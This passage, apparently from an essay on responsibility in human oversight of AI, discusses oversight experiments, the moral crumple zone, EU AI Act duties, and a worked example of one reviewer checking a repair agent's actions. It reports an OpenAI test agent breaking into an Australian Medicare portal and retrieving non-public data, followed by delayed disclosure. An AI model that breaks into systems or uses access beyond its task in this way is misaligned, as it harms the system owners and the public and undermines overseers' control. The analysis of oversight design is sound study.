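The overall effect on participants' sense of responsibility was significant (*H* = 98.87, *p* < 0.001). Participants with one action also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI system didn't change, but the results include a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.

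In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, decision support made decisions safer only when it left people no choice, and people then felt less responsible. The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains, but removing only some options didn't improve decisions in this experiment. They ask whether the law should require human oversight where safety depends on taking the human's choice away.

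No participant could have prevented the last crash, so on Sterz and colleagues' conditions none was responsible for preventing it. Yet those who had two or more useless actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. The ratings may partly reflect the earlier rounds, in which participants' choices did matter. The participants were also novices in a simulation, and the questionnaire measured only how responsible they felt. Still, the result suggests that a company could make an overseer feel more responsible just by giving her a second useless button. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices.

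The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the danger a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human near an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. The factory worker is in this position when her managers blame her because she stood nearest to the machine. An overseer with two useless buttons may be in a worse one, because she may blame herself, and then nobody will ask who designed the buttons.

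An overseer whose only option is to approve an action may rightly feel that she decided nothing, but she will be on record as having approved it.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of the consistency rule into law for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

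- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In the engineers' terms, the deployer has to supply ability and authority before it assigns responsibility.

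Under the Act, organisations that neglect these duties can be fined. Neither article imposes a duty on an employee who oversees a system or exposes her to a fine, although a self-employed person who uses such a system at work can be a deployer. The Act therefore applies the consistency rule to whoever assigns the post, as it should. But it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining an overseer for an accident she couldn't have prevented, so other rules would have to protect her from becoming a moral crumple zone.

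Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for being concrete about stop buttons but vague about understanding, and they expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means. Neither article limits the number of decisions one person may oversee. Baum and colleagues think writing an agent's agenda could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26. They leave open whether it could also count as a substantial modification, which under Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider.

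The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force and moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### The Medicare portal

Articles 14 and 26 concern systems that organisations sell or use. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was still testing broke into an Australian government website. A rule against releasing systems that nobody can oversee would not have covered this agent either, so the rule needs to apply whenever an agent can reach the outside world.

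OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

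The company had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Nobody at the agency that runs Medicare saw the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, saying, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

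The breach and the late notice raise different questions about control. OpenAI didn't intend the break-in, and perhaps nobody there knew about it at the time. But it had chosen the agent's task and the test conditions, so it had to answer for the result even before anyone established a fault. Kwon accepted more than this, saying that the breach "should not have happened", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they aren't meant to. If OpenAI could have had such an alarm in June, its lack of control that night was partly its own doing.

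People don't need a theory of responsibility without control to fairly blame OpenAI for the late notice, because the company could easily have written to the government the day it learned of the breach. The delay also counts against the claim that a person who writes, checks and revises an agent's limits has done everything her role requires. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing its records, as an overseer should, but then took four weeks to tell the agency whose portal its agent had entered.

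Kwon answered for the company as one of its senior officers, and he didn't pass the blame to whoever had been watching the test.

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties, much as American pilots do. A "failure to prevent" offence could follow either approach that courts have taken to companies. The offence would be fairer if a company could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable care, as the Canadian city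 could in the case about its rubbish.

### Three thousand actions in a shift

Suppose a large landlord uses an AI agent to handle repairs. The agent reads and answers tenants' messages, books engineers and closes requests. It takes 3,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, and the landlord employs one reviewer, who can only approve or reject each action. Without breaks, she has 9.6 seconds per action. Rejecting one means filling in a form that takes a minute and a half, which uses up the time for about nine others.

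One tenant writes that her boiler flame has turned yellow and that she has had headaches all week, which are signs of carbon monoxide poisoning. The agent books an engineer for three weeks later, the reviewer clicks "approve", and the tenant ends up in hospital.

The landlord may point out that the reviewer had the message in front of her and the authority to reject the booking. She could perhaps have recognised the danger in 9.6 seconds, but nobody can give 3,000 messages in a row that much attention. She is like the good driver who makes nine errors in five minutes. If the landlord blames her, it is using her as a moral crumple zone, and she may even think she deserves the blame because she clicked.

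If a proper check takes two minutes, the reviewer can check 240 actions in a shift, or 8 per cent of the 3,000. Checking them all would take 100 hours and need thirteen reviewers. The landlord could hire that many, slow the agent down to 240 actions a shift, or choose carefully which actions the reviewer sees. If it decided that proper checks were too expensive, it can't claim they were impossible.

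The landlord could also set limits beforehand, as Baum and colleagues recommend. The agent would have to hold back any action that might concern gas, fire, flooding or a vulnerable tenant until the reviewer has checked it. Suppose this applies to 150 actions in a shift. Checking them takes the reviewer five hours, and in the other three she can check 90 of the remaining 2,850, chosen at random.

She has only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any particular mistake among those 2,850, so the random checks can't be relied on to protect the tenant with the yellow flame if the agent fails to hold her message back. But they are good at finding repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same kind of mistake in one action in a hundred, she has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing it in one shift, and about 99 per cent in five. She can be responsible for making these checks and acting on what she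 finds, but being responsible for every action would require more than she can do.

Suppose the landlord uses this arrangement, but the tenant never uses the word "gas", so the agent doesn't hold back her message. Here is roughly what the three parties may have to do, explain, pay for or accept blame for.

| | Do | Explain | Pay for | Accept blame for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Check the 150 held actions and the random 90; stop the agent if she sees a dangerous pattern; say if she can't keep up | How she made her checks, and why she passed anything she examined | Normally nothing | Carelessly passing an action that she had time to check; recording checks that she didn't make |
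| Landlord | Set the limits; test them on old messages; employ enough reviewers; warn tenants when something goes wrong | Why it used the agent, what limits it set, and what happened to the tenant's message | The tenant's injury, even if it took reasonable care | Demanding 3,000 checks from one person; ignoring a reviewer's warning; a careless list of dangers |
| Developer | Make sure the agent can follow the limits, keep honest records and stop on command; tell the landlord about known weaknesses | Why the agent didn't hold the message back | Injury caused by a defect in the software, even without fault | Hiding a weakness that it knew about, or failing to make obvious tests |

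The reviewer isn't responsible for the yellow flame, because the agent never showed her the message. Her managers can ask how she spent the shift, since she controlled that. If she had told them in March that she could check only 240 actions and they had ignored her, they would be more to blame. If she kept quiet and marked hundreds of unread actions as checked, she misled people who rely on the record, though a manager who pressed her to do it deserves more of the blame. A signed promise to accept blame for all 3,000 actions would not change this, for the same reason that the colonel's form couldn't make her blameworthy for the killings.

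How responsibility is divided between the landlord and the developer depends on who wrote the list of dangers. If the landlord wrote a list of words and left out "flame", the landlord set inadequate limits and the developer's software followed them correctly. If the landlord asked the agent to hold back anything that might concern gas, the developer has to explain why the agent didn't recognise a well-known sign of danger. Under rules like the revised Product Liability Directive, the developer may then have to pay for the injury even if it wasn't negligent.

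It may also turn out that the landlord tested its limits on thousands of old messages, the developer disclosed everything it knew, and both had good reason to expect that the agent would hold such a message back. Then nobody is to blame, but by Honoré's argument the landlord should still pay, because it saves money by using the agent and the tenant had no say in whether an agent would read her messages.

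The tenant also shouldn't have to question the landlord, the developer and the reviewer in turn. The landlord should speak to her first, because it chose the agent and she is its tenant, and it should get the records and an explanation from the developer without her having to ask. The reviewer may also write to her, but the landlord shouldn't send the reviewer to apologise in its place.
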